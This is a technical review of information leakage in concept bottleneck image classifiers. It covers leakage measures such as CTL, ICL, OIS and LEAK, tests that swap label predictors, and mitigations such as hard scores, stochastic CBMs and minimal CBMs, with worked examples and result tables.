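The "black wing" score of 0.9 for crows, 0.8 for cormorants and 0.1 for gulls carries 1.58 bits of information about the species, compared with 0.92 for the true wing value, so its CTL is (1.58 − 0.92) / 1.58 = 0.42. If the "hooked beak" score always equals the true value, its CTL is 0 and the model's average CTL is 0.21. The ICL between the two scores is 0.49.

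The calculation requires the true value of every concept for a set of test images. The researchers estimate mutual information and entropy from the distances between each data point and its three nearest neighbours, so they don't have to train another model. They conclude that one model leaks more than another only if at least one of the two scores is clearly higher and the other is not clearly lower.

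The averages can hide a serious leak. If the wing score were the only leaky one among CUB's 112 concepts, the average CTL would be 0.004, so the paper also reports scores for each concept. Like the inequality it comes from, CTL can miss leakage when the label information a score loses through concept errors cancels the information it gains. It also misses information that several scores reveal only in combination.

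ICL compares two scores with each other, whereas the earlier definition of interconcept leakage compares a score with the true value of another concept. Suppose two unrelated concepts each have a score that also varies with whether the photograph is bright or dark. Each score reveals the brightness but not the other concept. If all combinations of the two concepts and brightness are equally common, ICL is 0.5. A high ICL can therefore mean that two scores share information about something other than their concepts.

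Comparing models that use probabilities with models that use logits is also difficult. Converting one into the other leaves mutual information unchanged, but the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its scale. ICL can therefore change even when the information has not.

### Predicting the effect of corrections

The researchers tested whether the two scores predict how poorly a CBM performs when given true concept values. They measured this as the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true values minus the accuracy of the CBM's own label predictor on the same values. A large difference means that the CBM's label predictor had learned to rely on inputs that differ from the true values.

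They trained at least 60 models on each dataset, varying λ (the weight on the concept losses) from very low to high. The table gives the correlation between each leakage measure and this difference. OIS is the oracle impurity score, an older measure described below.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy table, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Toy table, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
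| Simple shapes (dSprites), uncorrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Simple shapes (dSprites), correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The correlation for CTL was statistically significant on all eight datasets. Only CTL systematically outperformed OIS, although the paper says both of its scores did. OIS narrowly beat ICL on three datasets.

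On the skin lesion dataset, the closest to medical use, CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Including models with almost no concept supervision also makes a high correlation easier to achieve. A developer choosing among several reasonably trained models would probably find CTL less predictive.

The researchers treat a loss of accuracy after concepts are corrected as certain evidence of leakage, but warn that the absence of a loss does not rule leakage out. However, a model can lose accuracy without leaking. Suppose the label is "yes" when at least one of two concepts is present, and the encoder outputs 0.95 for every concept that is present and 0.45 for every one that is absent. These outputs reveal only whether each concept is present. A model that adds them and predicts "yes" when the sum exceeds 1.15 is always right. If the outputs are corrected to 1 and 0, an input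 with only one concept present has a sum of 1, and the model wrongly predicts "no".

| Concepts present | Sum of the scores | Sum of the true values | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 | 0 | No |
| One | 1.40 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 1.90 | 2 | Yes |

A label predictor with a cut-off at 1.15 gets every label right when given the scores, but when given the true values it gets the label wrong whenever exactly one concept is present. It fails only because the scores and the true values are on different scales. Each score carries exactly the same information as its true concept, so CTL and ICL are both zero.

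### What increases leakage

The researchers then used CTL and ICL to test four possible causes of leakage, including weak concept supervision. Raising λ reduced leakage, but never to zero, and the minimum depended on the dataset and the kind of score. On 3dshapes, leakage eventually rose again as λ increased further. With λ at 10, 20 or 50, only three of every five models trained on the toy table exceeded 90% task accuracy.

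Leakage also depended on the form of the scores. The true concepts were all yes/no values, so representing them took very little room. At low λ, models that used logits leaked about as much as models that used probabilities. Raising λ reduced leakage less in the logit models, and their minimum leakage was higher.

The researchers tested incomplete concept lists by removing between a third and four-fifths of the concepts from each of five datasets. The accuracy of a predictor given the true concepts fell from nearly 100% to between 66% and 84%. Leakage increased in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and λ. Task accuracy fell at high λ but stayed about the same at low λ, because leaked information made up for the missing concepts.

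A label predictor that was too simple for the task also usually increased leakage. This problem is easy to confuse with an incomplete concept list, because in both cases the predictor does poorly even when given the true concepts. The paper recommends training several predictors on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If a more flexible predictor does much better, the linear one was too simple. If none does well, the list is probably incomplete. The paper also suggests training an ordinary network for comparison, which can show whether the images contain enough information for the task.

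### Measuring vectors

CTL and ICL do not work on the vectors that a concept embedding model (CEM) passes to its label predictor. The bias in mutual information estimates depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting an estimate for a single yes/no value from one for a vector of 16 numbers would give an unreliable result. For CEMs, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* instead compares the information in one model's vectors with that in another's.

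CEMs were more accurate when their vectors carried more information about the label. Their concept accuracy did not predict their task accuracy. With stronger concept supervision, each vector carried more information about both its own concept and the others. But the concept probabilities shown to the user leaked less, so someone who checked only those would conclude the model had improved.

The evidence for interconcept leakage is weaker here than for ordinary CBMs, because the researchers could not subtract the information that the true concepts carry about one another. When concepts are correlated, a vector that represents its own concept better will also predict the others better, even without leakage. Correlation cannot explain this improvement when the concepts are independent.

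The researchers also found what they call alignment leakage. In a CEM, correcting a concept to its true value selects whichever of its two vectors matches the image. An encoder that recognises the concept can put more label information into the matching vector. Corrections then improve the answer partly because they select the more informative vector. This happened on the toy table and CUB but not on the other three datasets tested. A CEM's good response to corrections is therefore not evidence that it leaks little.

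### Comparing two classifiers

Makonnen and colleagues estimate I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information that the whole set of concept scores provides about the label beyond what the true concepts provide. They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the scores. Each classifier's average loss on new data, measured in bits, estimates the remaining uncertainty about the label. The estimated leakage is the first classifier's loss minus the second's.

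In the four-value example, the score for C also reveals the label U. A good classifier given only C assigns a probability of 0.5 to each label and has a loss of 1 bit. A perfect classifier that is also given the score has zero loss, so the estimate is correctly 1 bit. If the second classifier assigned only 0.8 to the right label each time, its loss would be 0.32 bits and the estimate would fall to 0.68 bits.

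Overconfidence in the first classifier instead makes the estimate too high. For example, if it assigned a probability of 0.9 to one label and was right half the time, its loss would be 1.74 bits. Makonnen and colleagues therefore adjust each classifier's confidence to match how often it is right.

The researchers tested the method on artificial data with 500 or 2,500 features and 50 or 200 concepts. Some features determined the concepts, while others affected the label and leaked into the scores. They varied the split between the two groups over 30 levels and repeated each setting five times. In nearly all settings, the leakage estimate fell as fewer features were available to leak.

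XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, gave more stable results than a small neural network or a random forest. A few estimates were negative, all in settings with 500 features. The true quantity cannot be negative, but an estimate can be when the second classifier does worse than the first.

The simulation mainly shows that the estimate moves in the right direction. It gives little evidence that an estimate of 0.3 bits, for example, is close to the true amount. This measure also misses mixing between concepts when the concept list is complete. CTL can detect that mixing, so the two measures are useful together.

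### Impurity scores

In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed two earlier measures, one of which is the oracle impurity score (OIS). To calculate it, a researcher trains small networks to predict each concept's true value from every other concept's score, then repeats the test with the other concepts' true values as inputs. OIS summarises the differences in AUC between the two sets of results.

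Measuring OIS takes a lot of computation because each ordered pair of concepts needs its own network, and CUB's 112 concepts form 12,432 such pairs. The result also depends on the networks' random starting points. In the tests of CTL and ICL, repeated OIS measurements of the same model varied too much to distinguish models with very different amounts of leakage.

OIS was also well above zero for hard CBMs, which the researchers consider free of leakage by construction. That assumption is too strong, since patterned errors can make even hard scores leak. But random errors can also raise OIS, because it counts losses of predictive information as well as gains. In the tumour example, the true grade predicts the stage with an AUC of 0.80, while a grade score that is wrong for one patient in ten, at random, predicts it with an AUC of 0.74. OIS counts this difference as impurity even though the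 score has lost information about the stage.

The niche impurity score (NIS) tests whether a group of concept scores can jointly predict a concept outside the group. It could in principle find information that pairwise comparisons miss, but NIS was high even for hard CBMs and tended to be lower for models with more leakage, so it is a poor choice for comparing models.

### Starting with the least relevant concepts

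*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* introduces a measure called LEAK, based on the idea that irrelevant concepts should not predict the label. The researchers rank concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. They train one linear classifier on the true value of the first concept and another on the model's score for it. They repeat this with the first two concepts, the first three and so on, up to all k concepts.

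Let gap_ℓ be the F1 of the classifier given the first ℓ scores minus the F1 of the classifier given the true values. Then

LEAK = (average of max(gap_ℓ, 0)) ÷ (1 − average F1 from the true values).

Suppose there are two concepts. Their true values give an F1 of 0.5 with one concept and 1.0 with both, while the model's scores give 0.9 and 1.0. The scores therefore gain 0.4 and 0 over the true values, an average of 0.2. The true values average 0.75, so the largest possible average gain is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. LEAK is the actual gain divided by the largest possible gain, or 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8.

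The researchers compared an ordinary CBM with models that get their concept labels from vision-language models. Every model used the same human-designed concept list. The tasks were to find a red pill shape in generated scenes, to predict a celebrity's recorded gender from a photograph (CelebA), and to identify bird species (CUB).

| Model | Scenes: label F1 | Scenes: LEAK | CelebA: label F1 | CelebA: LEAK | CUB: label F1 | CUB: LEAK |
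|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| CBM with labels from LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

Models with similar overall leakage can differ in which concepts leak. On CelebA, the ordinary CBM and LaBo had nearly the same LEAK, but a few concepts, such as "big lips" and "bald", caused most of it in the ordinary CBM, while in LaBo it was spread thinly over the whole list. All the models had a positive gap even when the classifiers received every concept, so the models' scores must have carried information from outside the list.

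A low LEAK can mean just that the scores are not useful for the task. VLG-CBM had the lowest value on the generated scenes, but its label predictions were close to guessing. The near-zero values on CUB are also weak evidence against leakage. The cleaned-up concept labels describe the species so well that imperfect scores rarely beat them, and LEAK excludes cases where the scores do worse. Because the classifiers are linear, LEAK can also miss information that only a more flexible label predictor could use.

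The paper concludes that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated, but its results support this more clearly for leakage than for quality in general. On CelebA, the CBM with labels from LLaVA had the second-highest concept accuracy and the highest LEAK. Two other quality measures were correlated with concept accuracy. One was a version of OIS calculated with random forests, and the other was disentanglement, the extent to which each score predicts only one true concept.

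The paper reports concept accuracies as AUCs, which are hard to interpret because some are as low as 0.17, while uninformative scores should average about 0.5.

### Swapping label predictors

If two CBMs use the same concept list and their concept scores mean what the concept names suggest, one model's label predictor should work with the other's encoder. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, test this by training five models from different random starting points and trying all 20 pairings of one model's encoder with another's label predictor. The swap drop is a model's original accuracy minus its accuracy with another model's encoder.

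One task used drawings of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five classes. The table shows the results for ordinary joint training.

| λ | Accuracy with own encoder | Accuracy with another encoder | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26% | 57% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 52% |

With weak concept supervision, each encoder and its label predictor developed their own code for passing information about the shapes. With another model's encoder, label predictors were little more accurate than random guessing among the five classes. But concept accuracy had also fallen almost to chance, so an ordinary accuracy check would have revealed the problem. The swap test would be more useful for models like the two at the start of this section, which predict every concept correctly.

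Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also trained one encoder with five label predictors at once, hiding a random fifth of the concept scores from each. At λ = 0.1, this raised post-swap accuracy from 26% to 49%. A code that only one label predictor can decode is less useful in this kind of training.

On CUB, with λ = 1, swapping lowered accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the models detect concepts reliably, but the swap test cannot find leakage that every model learns in the same way. For example, CUB encoders that recognise the species and output its shared concept labels would work well with any of the label predictors. A detector that relied on the blue ink in the tumour example would also pass the test.

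In another test, the researchers gave each CUB label predictor the true concepts but shuffled which concept went to which input. Accuracy fell from at least 98% to about 0.5%, the rate expected from guessing among 200 species, so the predictors were not merely counting how many concepts were present. The test does not show whether the encoder's scores leak, because it uses only true concept values.

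Comparing the encoders can also identify doubtful scores in a single image. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, which the model misidentified as a shiny cowbird, the five encoders gave "grey leg" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Someone who saw only one of these scores might have thought it was nearly certain.

### A near-zero leakage score that misleads

*Measuring What Matters* reports near-zero leakage scores for an energy-based CBM, based on a test in which models sort drawings of fictional robots into two types. The researchers controlled the rule that determines a robot's type and deliberately gave the models an incomplete list of 12 concepts. The type depends partly on whether the robot's feet are pointy or flat, but the list named only six of the ten foot shapes.

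The study compared the energy-based CBM with an ordinary CBM, a CEM and a probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept as a distribution over vectors. The energy-based model computes one encoding of the image and uses it to predict both the concepts and the label. It predicts the label from the concepts only after someone corrects at least one of them.

The table gives CTL and ICL from a single training run of each model. The last column comes from a separate test over ten runs, in which the researchers rounded the model's concept scores to yes/no answers at a threshold of 0.5. It gives the resulting change in accuracy on the robots selected for this test.

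| Model | CTL | ICL | Change with the model's own answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

The energy-based CBM has the lowest CTL and ICL, so choosing a model by these scores would favor it, even though its displayed concepts have no effect on its initial answer. Each model was run only once, so the exact scores and the ranking of the other three are uncertain.

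CTL can also suggest a problem where the answers are unaffected. The ordinary CBM has a CTL above zero, but rounding its scores didn't change its accuracy, so any label information that rounding removed wasn't helping it predict the label.

Replacing the concept scores with the model's own yes/no answers is an easy test because it doesn't require true concept labels. If the predicted label depended only on the answers shown to the user, it would stay the same. A loss of accuracy can come from leakage, from a label prediction that bypasses the concepts, or from a mismatch of scale like the one in the earlier example, so a developer still has to find the cause.

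With concept labels from CLIP, the energy-based CBM lost 44.5 points on the selected robots when it received its own yes/no answers and 43.2 points when it received the true ones. The losses were nearly equal, so most of the drop came from switching to yes/no concepts, whether or not the answers were right.

The researchers also corrected concept values for real photographs of 25 CUB species, using the annotators' labels for each image. Correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%, but lowered that of a label-free CBM from 84.8% to 44.5%. This comparison also comes from a single run, but the label-free model clearly relied on something other than the true values of its concepts.

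### Matching the test to the failure

A developer needs more than one of these tests, since each can miss faults that another would find. For some faults, the best tests are those in earlier sections, such as hiding parts of an image or giving a model the concepts from a different one.

| Failure | Test that reveals it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One score carries extra label information | CTL for that concept | Information that several scores reveal only in combination |
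| The scores together add label information to the true concepts | Compare classifiers with and without the scores | Mixing between concepts on a complete list |
| A score carries extra information about other concepts | ICL, followed by predicting the other true concepts from the score | Extra information offset by concept errors |
| A detector uses the wrong evidence | Hide or change parts of the image, or test images in which the concept and its usual companion differ | Evidence that nobody thought to vary |
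| The label predictor ignores the concepts | Give it the concepts from a different image and see whether accuracy falls | Concepts that affect the answer but don't mean what their names say |
| A side channel determines the answer | Replace the side channel with a random one, and separately replace the concepts | Whether a concept's weight also reflects a missing concept |

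## Restricting what a concept score can carry

In the four-value example, the score for C was 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 or 0.1, and the small differences revealed the unlisted feature U. A developer can round the differences away, keep the label predictor from learning to use them, or train the encoder not to produce them. Each method also removes information the model was using, so accuracy usually falls when the concept list is incomplete.

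### Hard scores and independent training

With independent training, the label predictor doesn't receive the encoder's scores until test time, so it can't learn a code hidden in them. A hard CBM also rounds the scores before passing them to the label predictor.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo compared these options on two tasks with incomplete concept lists. The first was identifying handwritten digits from measurements such as length and thickness, each recorded as small, medium or large. The second used CUB with 45 concepts. The label predictor was a small network designed to produce logical rules.

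| Training | Digits | CUB, 45 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 98.2% | 72.3% |
| Sequential | 52.3% | 65.2% |
| Independent, soft scores | 45.1% | 53.7% |
| Independent, hard scores | 46.3% | 56.1% |
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 84.4% |

Better concept detection can't explain the joint model's lead of about 50 points on the digits, because it predicted concepts less accurately than the other CBMs (83.4% against 89.9%). The gap between sequential and independent training on CUB is weaker evidence of leakage, because a label predictor trained on the encoder's scores can also learn to correct for its mistakes.

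Soft scores did slightly worse than hard ones under independent training, probably because the label predictor had learned from zeros and ones and then received numbers in between. With a decision tree as the label predictor, soft and hard scores gave identical accuracy. A tree trained on zeros and ones normally splits halfway between them, so it effectively rounds the soft scores.

The restriction can also have little effect on a CBM's score. On a third task, predicting which intensive care patients would die, all four kinds of CBM scored between 82% and 84%. The ordinary network scored 92.7%, so even the joint model recovered little of the information missing from the concepts.

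### Can a hard model leak?

Ragkousis and Parbhoo call their hard CBM leakage-free, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* also treats hard models as leakage-free. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* assumes that they can leak. The disagreement is partly about definitions. If leakage means information in the differences among scores on the same side of 0.5, a hard score can't leak, because rounding removes those differences. But hard scores do leak when their errors follow a pattern, if leakage means any information beyond the true concept.

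Whether the leaked information affects the answer then depends on the encoder's errors and the label predictor's training. Two earlier examples have different outcomes. In the first, the encoder outputs "yes" for C only when U is also present, and the label is U. In the second, the encoder outputs the tumour's stage under the name "grade", and the label is a treatment that depends only on stage.

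| Example | Best accuracy from the true concept | Label predictor trained on true values | Label predictor trained on hard scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and U | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Grade and stage | 80% | 100% | 100% |

In the first example, the true C doesn't help predict the label, so a label predictor trained on it can only guess, and independent training works as intended. In the second, a label predictor trained on the true grade learns to recommend treatment for high-grade tumours. At test time it receives the stage instead, and every recommendation is correct. It gains 20 points from leaked information that it wasn't trained to use. An encoder could come to output the stage instead of the grade without seeing the label, because a tumour's size was easier to detect than its grade.

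Hard scores also carry more information as the list of concepts grows. Eight yes/no answers allow 256 patterns, enough to give each of CUB's 200 species its own. This helps explain why rounding did not lower the species accuracy of the concept-only encoder in the audit by Saralajew and colleagues. Kalampalikis and colleagues credit earlier work, including the paper on hard models, with identifying a second source of surplus accuracy. Label predictors can exploit irrelevant concepts, and rounding does not prevent this.

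That paper proposes SupCBM, which trains the concept predictions directly on the class label and has no separate label predictor. It uses a two-level list, with several more detailed descriptions under each concept that people can perceive without further reasoning. The paper reports that this eliminates leakage and comes close to an ordinary network's accuracy. Without a label predictor, no component can learn to read a code in the finished concept scores. But training on the class label encourages the scores themselves to carry class information. If some birds of a species have a feature and others don't, training on the species can push their scores for it closer together. The claim to have eliminated leakage therefore doesn't necessarily hold under the concept-by-concept definitions.

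### Updating related concepts after a correction

Rounding each score separately also discards useful information about which concepts tend to occur together. Suppose a bird is in shadow, and the encoder gives "black wing" and "black tail" a probability of 0.5 each. If wings and tails match in 90% of birds, the chance that this bird's wing and tail differ is only 10%, but treating the two concepts as independent gives 50%.

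Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, observed that training the label predictor on predicted probabilities improves its answers but corrupts the concepts and makes corrections less effective. They trace the problem partly to incomplete concept lists, for which they add a side channel, and partly to concept predictors that are too limited. Their autoregressive model predicts the concepts in sequence, basing each one on the image and on the hard values of the concepts before it:

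P(wing, tail | image) = P(wing | image) × P(tail | wing, image).

For the bird in shadow, the model would give "black wing" a probability of 0.5, then give "black tail" 0.9 if the wing is black and 0.1 if it isn't. Once a birdwatcher confirms that the wing is black, the tail's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the birdwatcher instead confirms that the tail is black, the wing's probability should rise too, but the wing comes earlier in the sequence, so its new probability has to be calculated with Bayes' rule: 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

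Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues avoid the sequence in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). Their encoder predicts the concepts' logits and how they vary together, while the label predictor still receives only zeros and ones. Correcting one concept updates the others by the formula that Marcou and colleagues later extended to a side channel. If the wing's logit is −1 and the tail's is −0.5, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, correcting the wing's logit to 3 raises the tail's by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, to 2.7. The tail's probability rises from 0.38 to 0.94. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds this method to a trained CBM without retraining it from scratch.

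These models explicitly represent correlations between concepts, so the soft scores don't need to carry them. The correlations can still cause errors. If the bird in shadow is one of the 10% with a black wing and a pale tail, correcting the wing prediction makes the tail prediction worse. This happens more often in places where wing and tail colors rarely match.

A little information also leaks through if a model draws its yes/no values at random in proportion to the scores. In the four-value example, one such draw predicts the label with 55% accuracy, compared with 50% after rounding and 100% from the soft score.

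Kalampalikis and colleagues tested both kinds of model on CUB and on photographs of ten types of clothing. The clothing task had eight concepts, all broad categories such as "tops" and "shoes". A predictor given the concepts' true values was 60% accurate.

| Model | Clothing accuracy | CUB accuracy | CUB concept accuracy | Training time on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 91.2% | 73.8% | 80.9% | 1 |
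| Autoregressive CBM | 52.3% | 67.0% | 94.2% | 14.1 times as long |
| Stochastic CBM | 57.7% | 70.6% | 90.3% | 9.2 times as long |

On the clothing data, the ordinary CBM's accuracy was 31 points higher than its concepts could support, while neither hard model exceeded that limit. On CUB, the hard models were three to seven points less accurate at predicting species but much better at predicting the concepts.

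The evidence on corrections is mixed. Almudévar and colleagues found that autoregressive and stochastic models responded better to corrections than ordinary CBMs, whose errors could increase when someone corrected many concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues found that some corrections on CUB also made the stochastic model worse.

### Penalising everything except the concept

A hard model restricts information after the encoder has computed it. Almudévar and colleagues instead change what the encoder computes. Their starting point is that a concept's representation Z comes entirely from the image X, so the information in it splits into two parts:

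I(Z;X) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X|C).

The first part is information about the true concept C, and the second is everything else. In the four-value example, each part is 1 bit. The concept loss rewards the encoder only for increasing the first part, so reducing the second requires a separate penalty.

The penalty is based on the second part, I(Z;X|C). This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of Z for a single image and the distribution of Z across all images with the same concept value. It is zero only if the two distributions match for every image.

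The second distribution is difficult to compute, so the researchers replace it with a fixed target: a normal distribution with a variance of 1, centred on 3 if the concept is present and on −3 if it is absent. This substitution can only overstate the information, so reducing the result also lowers a ceiling on the leak. The encoder adds random noise with a variance of 1 to its output f(x). The divergence between two normal distributions of equal variance is then half the squared distance between their centres, which gives a simple training goal:

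task loss + β × concept losses + γ × sum of (f(x) − target)².

The noise is essential because without it an encoder could output 3.01 for crows and 2.99 for cormorants, incur almost no penalty, and still let the label predictor tell them apart. The noise makes the two sets of values overlap almost completely. If the encoder moves crows to 3.5 and cormorants to 2.5, the penalty implies a leak of at most 0.18 bits for these birds, and the actual leak is about 0.16 bits. The concept itself can still be read from the score because 3 and −3 are so far apart that the noise rarely changes a value's sign.

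The fixed targets also help keep corrections from favoring the wrong species. Suppose an ordinary CBM's logit for "black wing" is 2.2 for crows and 1.4 for cormorants. Correcting a cormorant's logit to the 95th percentile raises it to the crow's value, so correctly marking the wing as black becomes evidence that the bird is a crow. In a minimal CBM, the corrected logit is 3 for any bird with black wings.

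Almudévar and colleagues tested the method by leaving factors that help with the task off the concept list. They then measured how much the representation reduced uncertainty about those factors, beyond the reduction from the true concepts. In 3dshapes, the task was to name an object's shape from its colour and size. The researchers selected scenes so that the shape also depended on the floor and wall colours, which were not on the list. The table shows the share of uncertainty removed ("leak") and the task accuracy.

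| Model | 3dshapes: leak | 3dshapes: accuracy | CIFAR-10: leak | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CUB: leak | CUB: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Ordinary CBM | 18.1% | 100% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 18.4% | 29.7% | 18.2% | 68.9% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Stochastic CBM | 21.8% | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62.3% | 3.6% | 73.5% |
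| Minimal CBM, low γ | 2.5% | 100% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, medium γ | 0.2% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 70.8% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The autoregressive and stochastic models show about as much leakage as the ordinary CBM because the researchers measured leakage before the models converted their scores to yes/no values. The models' accuracy on 3dshapes shows that little of the leaked information reached the final prediction. A user who reads the soft probabilities of such a model still sees scores that contain leaked information.

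On 3dshapes, a strong enough penalty removes the leak. But at low γ, the minimal CBM still classifies every shape correctly, even though the other results suggest that the listed concepts support only about 30% accuracy. The leak measure, at 2.5%, does not capture this because it covers only the floor and wall colours, while the representation can encode the shape itself.

The effect on photographs is much smaller. The strongest penalty lowered measured leakage on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point, and the reduction on CUB was about the size of the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely is difficult on varied images. The method was better at removing information irrelevant to the task. On 3dshapes, the ordinary CBM's representation reduced uncertainty about the scene's orientation by 20.6%, while the minimal CBM's did not reduce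 it at any setting.

The penalty barely affected concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB at high γ. Minimal CBMs with low or medium γ also responded best to corrections, especially when the researchers corrected only some concepts.

A developer has to choose γ without labels for the missing factors, so can't use the leak measure in the table. The researchers suggest substituting the oracle impurity score, which ranked their models in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.90. The score did less well in the tests of CTL and ICL.

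### Separating factors and rejecting unfamiliar images

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from them. A linear layer predicts the label from only the numbers assigned to concepts. The remaining numbers can hold whatever else the reconstruction needs, such as the brightness of the photograph. Training with some concept labels helps tie each concept to its own number.

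A GlanceNet also checks whether a new image resembles its training images, and makes no prediction if it doesn't. This addresses cases in which concept scores don't meaningfully describe an unfamiliar object but still happen to separate the labels. For example, if an encoder had learned "is a 4" and "is a 5" from images of those two digits, the check could reject a 7 before the model used its scores to predict whether it was odd.

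It would not help in the digit experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, because the encoder in that experiment was trained on images that included 7s. The GlanceNet would there have to rely on separating the concepts from everything else.

Marconato and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GlanceNets match their numbers to the factors that generated the data, whereas interpretability requires matching them to the concepts in a person's vocabulary. GlanceNets also need a moderate number of concept labels. Ragkousis and Parbhoo object that the way GlanceNets reject images relies on assumptions about how the representations are distributed, and that these assumptions may not hold in practice.

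### Showing where soft scores are needed

Ragkousis and Parbhoo's method allows some leakage but shows where it enters. They first fit a decision tree to the true concept values. Each leaf holds the training images that share the same true values for the concepts tested on the path to it, and no further split on the true concepts usefully divides them. They then try to split each leaf again using the soft scores of the concepts already tested on its path. Every image in the leaf has the same true values for those concepts, so a soft score that divides the leaf must carry information beyond those values.

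In one CUB leaf, the listed concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The new split used the score for "solid breast pattern", with red-bellied birds below 70% and red-headed birds above. A user can accept this split or keep the hard tree's answer at that leaf. The tree doesn't show whether the score differs because of the breast or the head.

The drop in entropy at each new split measures the leak in bits. In a test with the digits 6, 8 and 9, splitting on soft scores from a separately trained encoder extended three of the tree's 15 leaves. In one of these leaves, the split reduced entropy by 0.23 bits and raised accuracy from 44.9% to 57.7%. With a jointly trained encoder, the split in the same leaf reduced entropy by 0.97 bits and raised accuracy to 80.7%.

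These figures may include some information from listed concepts. Every leaf must hold a minimum number of images, so the hard tree can't split on a concept that only a few images in the leaf have. A split on a soft score can use any threshold, and may capture some of the information that concept would have given.

Confining the soft scores to the leaves limits what they can add. On the first digit task, accuracy rose from 47.2% for the hard tree to 49.6% for the tree with soft scores at its leaves, slightly above the 48.4% of a tree that used soft scores throughout. On CUB, it rose only from 46.5% to 47.4%, while the fully soft tree reached 55.6%. Ragkousis and Parbhoo found that the total leak shrank as they added concepts to the CUB list.

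### Fixing which concepts can affect which labels

Kalampalikis and colleagues have the developer draw a graph of permitted links before training. In the clothing task, "clothes" can influence "tops", and "tops" can influence "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt", but "shoes" can't influence any of those three. Their model, CREAM, fixes the weight of every connection outside the graph at zero. It can include a side channel, which the researchers removed when they tested for leakage.

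Restricting only the links among concepts left accuracy at 90.3%, 30 points above the accuracy achievable from the true concepts. This surplus fell to about 8 points when the probabilities of competing categories had to sum to 1. Restricting the links from concepts to labels eliminated the surplus, and accuracy was 57.3%. The full model took 2.4 times as long to train on CUB as an ordinary CBM, much less time than the autoregressive and stochastic models.

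The links control which scores reach a label, but not what those scores contain. An encoder could still use different values of "tops" for the three garments. In this invented example, every score rounds to "yes", and a linear label predictor that sees only the score *s* gets all three right:

| Garment | Score for "tops" | T-shirt = 0 | Pullover = 10*s* − 7 | Shirt = 20*s* − 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
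| T-shirt | 0.6 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Pullover | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shirt | 1.0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

CREAM did not learn such a code in the experiment, perhaps because it is harder to learn than one spread across several concepts. The graph therefore doesn't guarantee the absence of a surplus, which may not hold for other tasks or training procedures. The graph can also be wrong. If a developer forbids a link that the task needs, the model can't use it.

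### What each method leaves open

| Method | What it restricts | What it assumes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard scores | Each score passes on only "yes" or "no" | Yes/no values are enough for the task | Patterned errors, and long lists that identify the label |
| Independent training | The label predictor learns only from true values | The true concepts predict the label well | Encoder errors that happen to track the label |
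| Autoregressive and stochastic CBMs | As for hard scores, with correlations modelled separately | Concepts go together in use as they did in training | Corrections that spread an outdated correlation |
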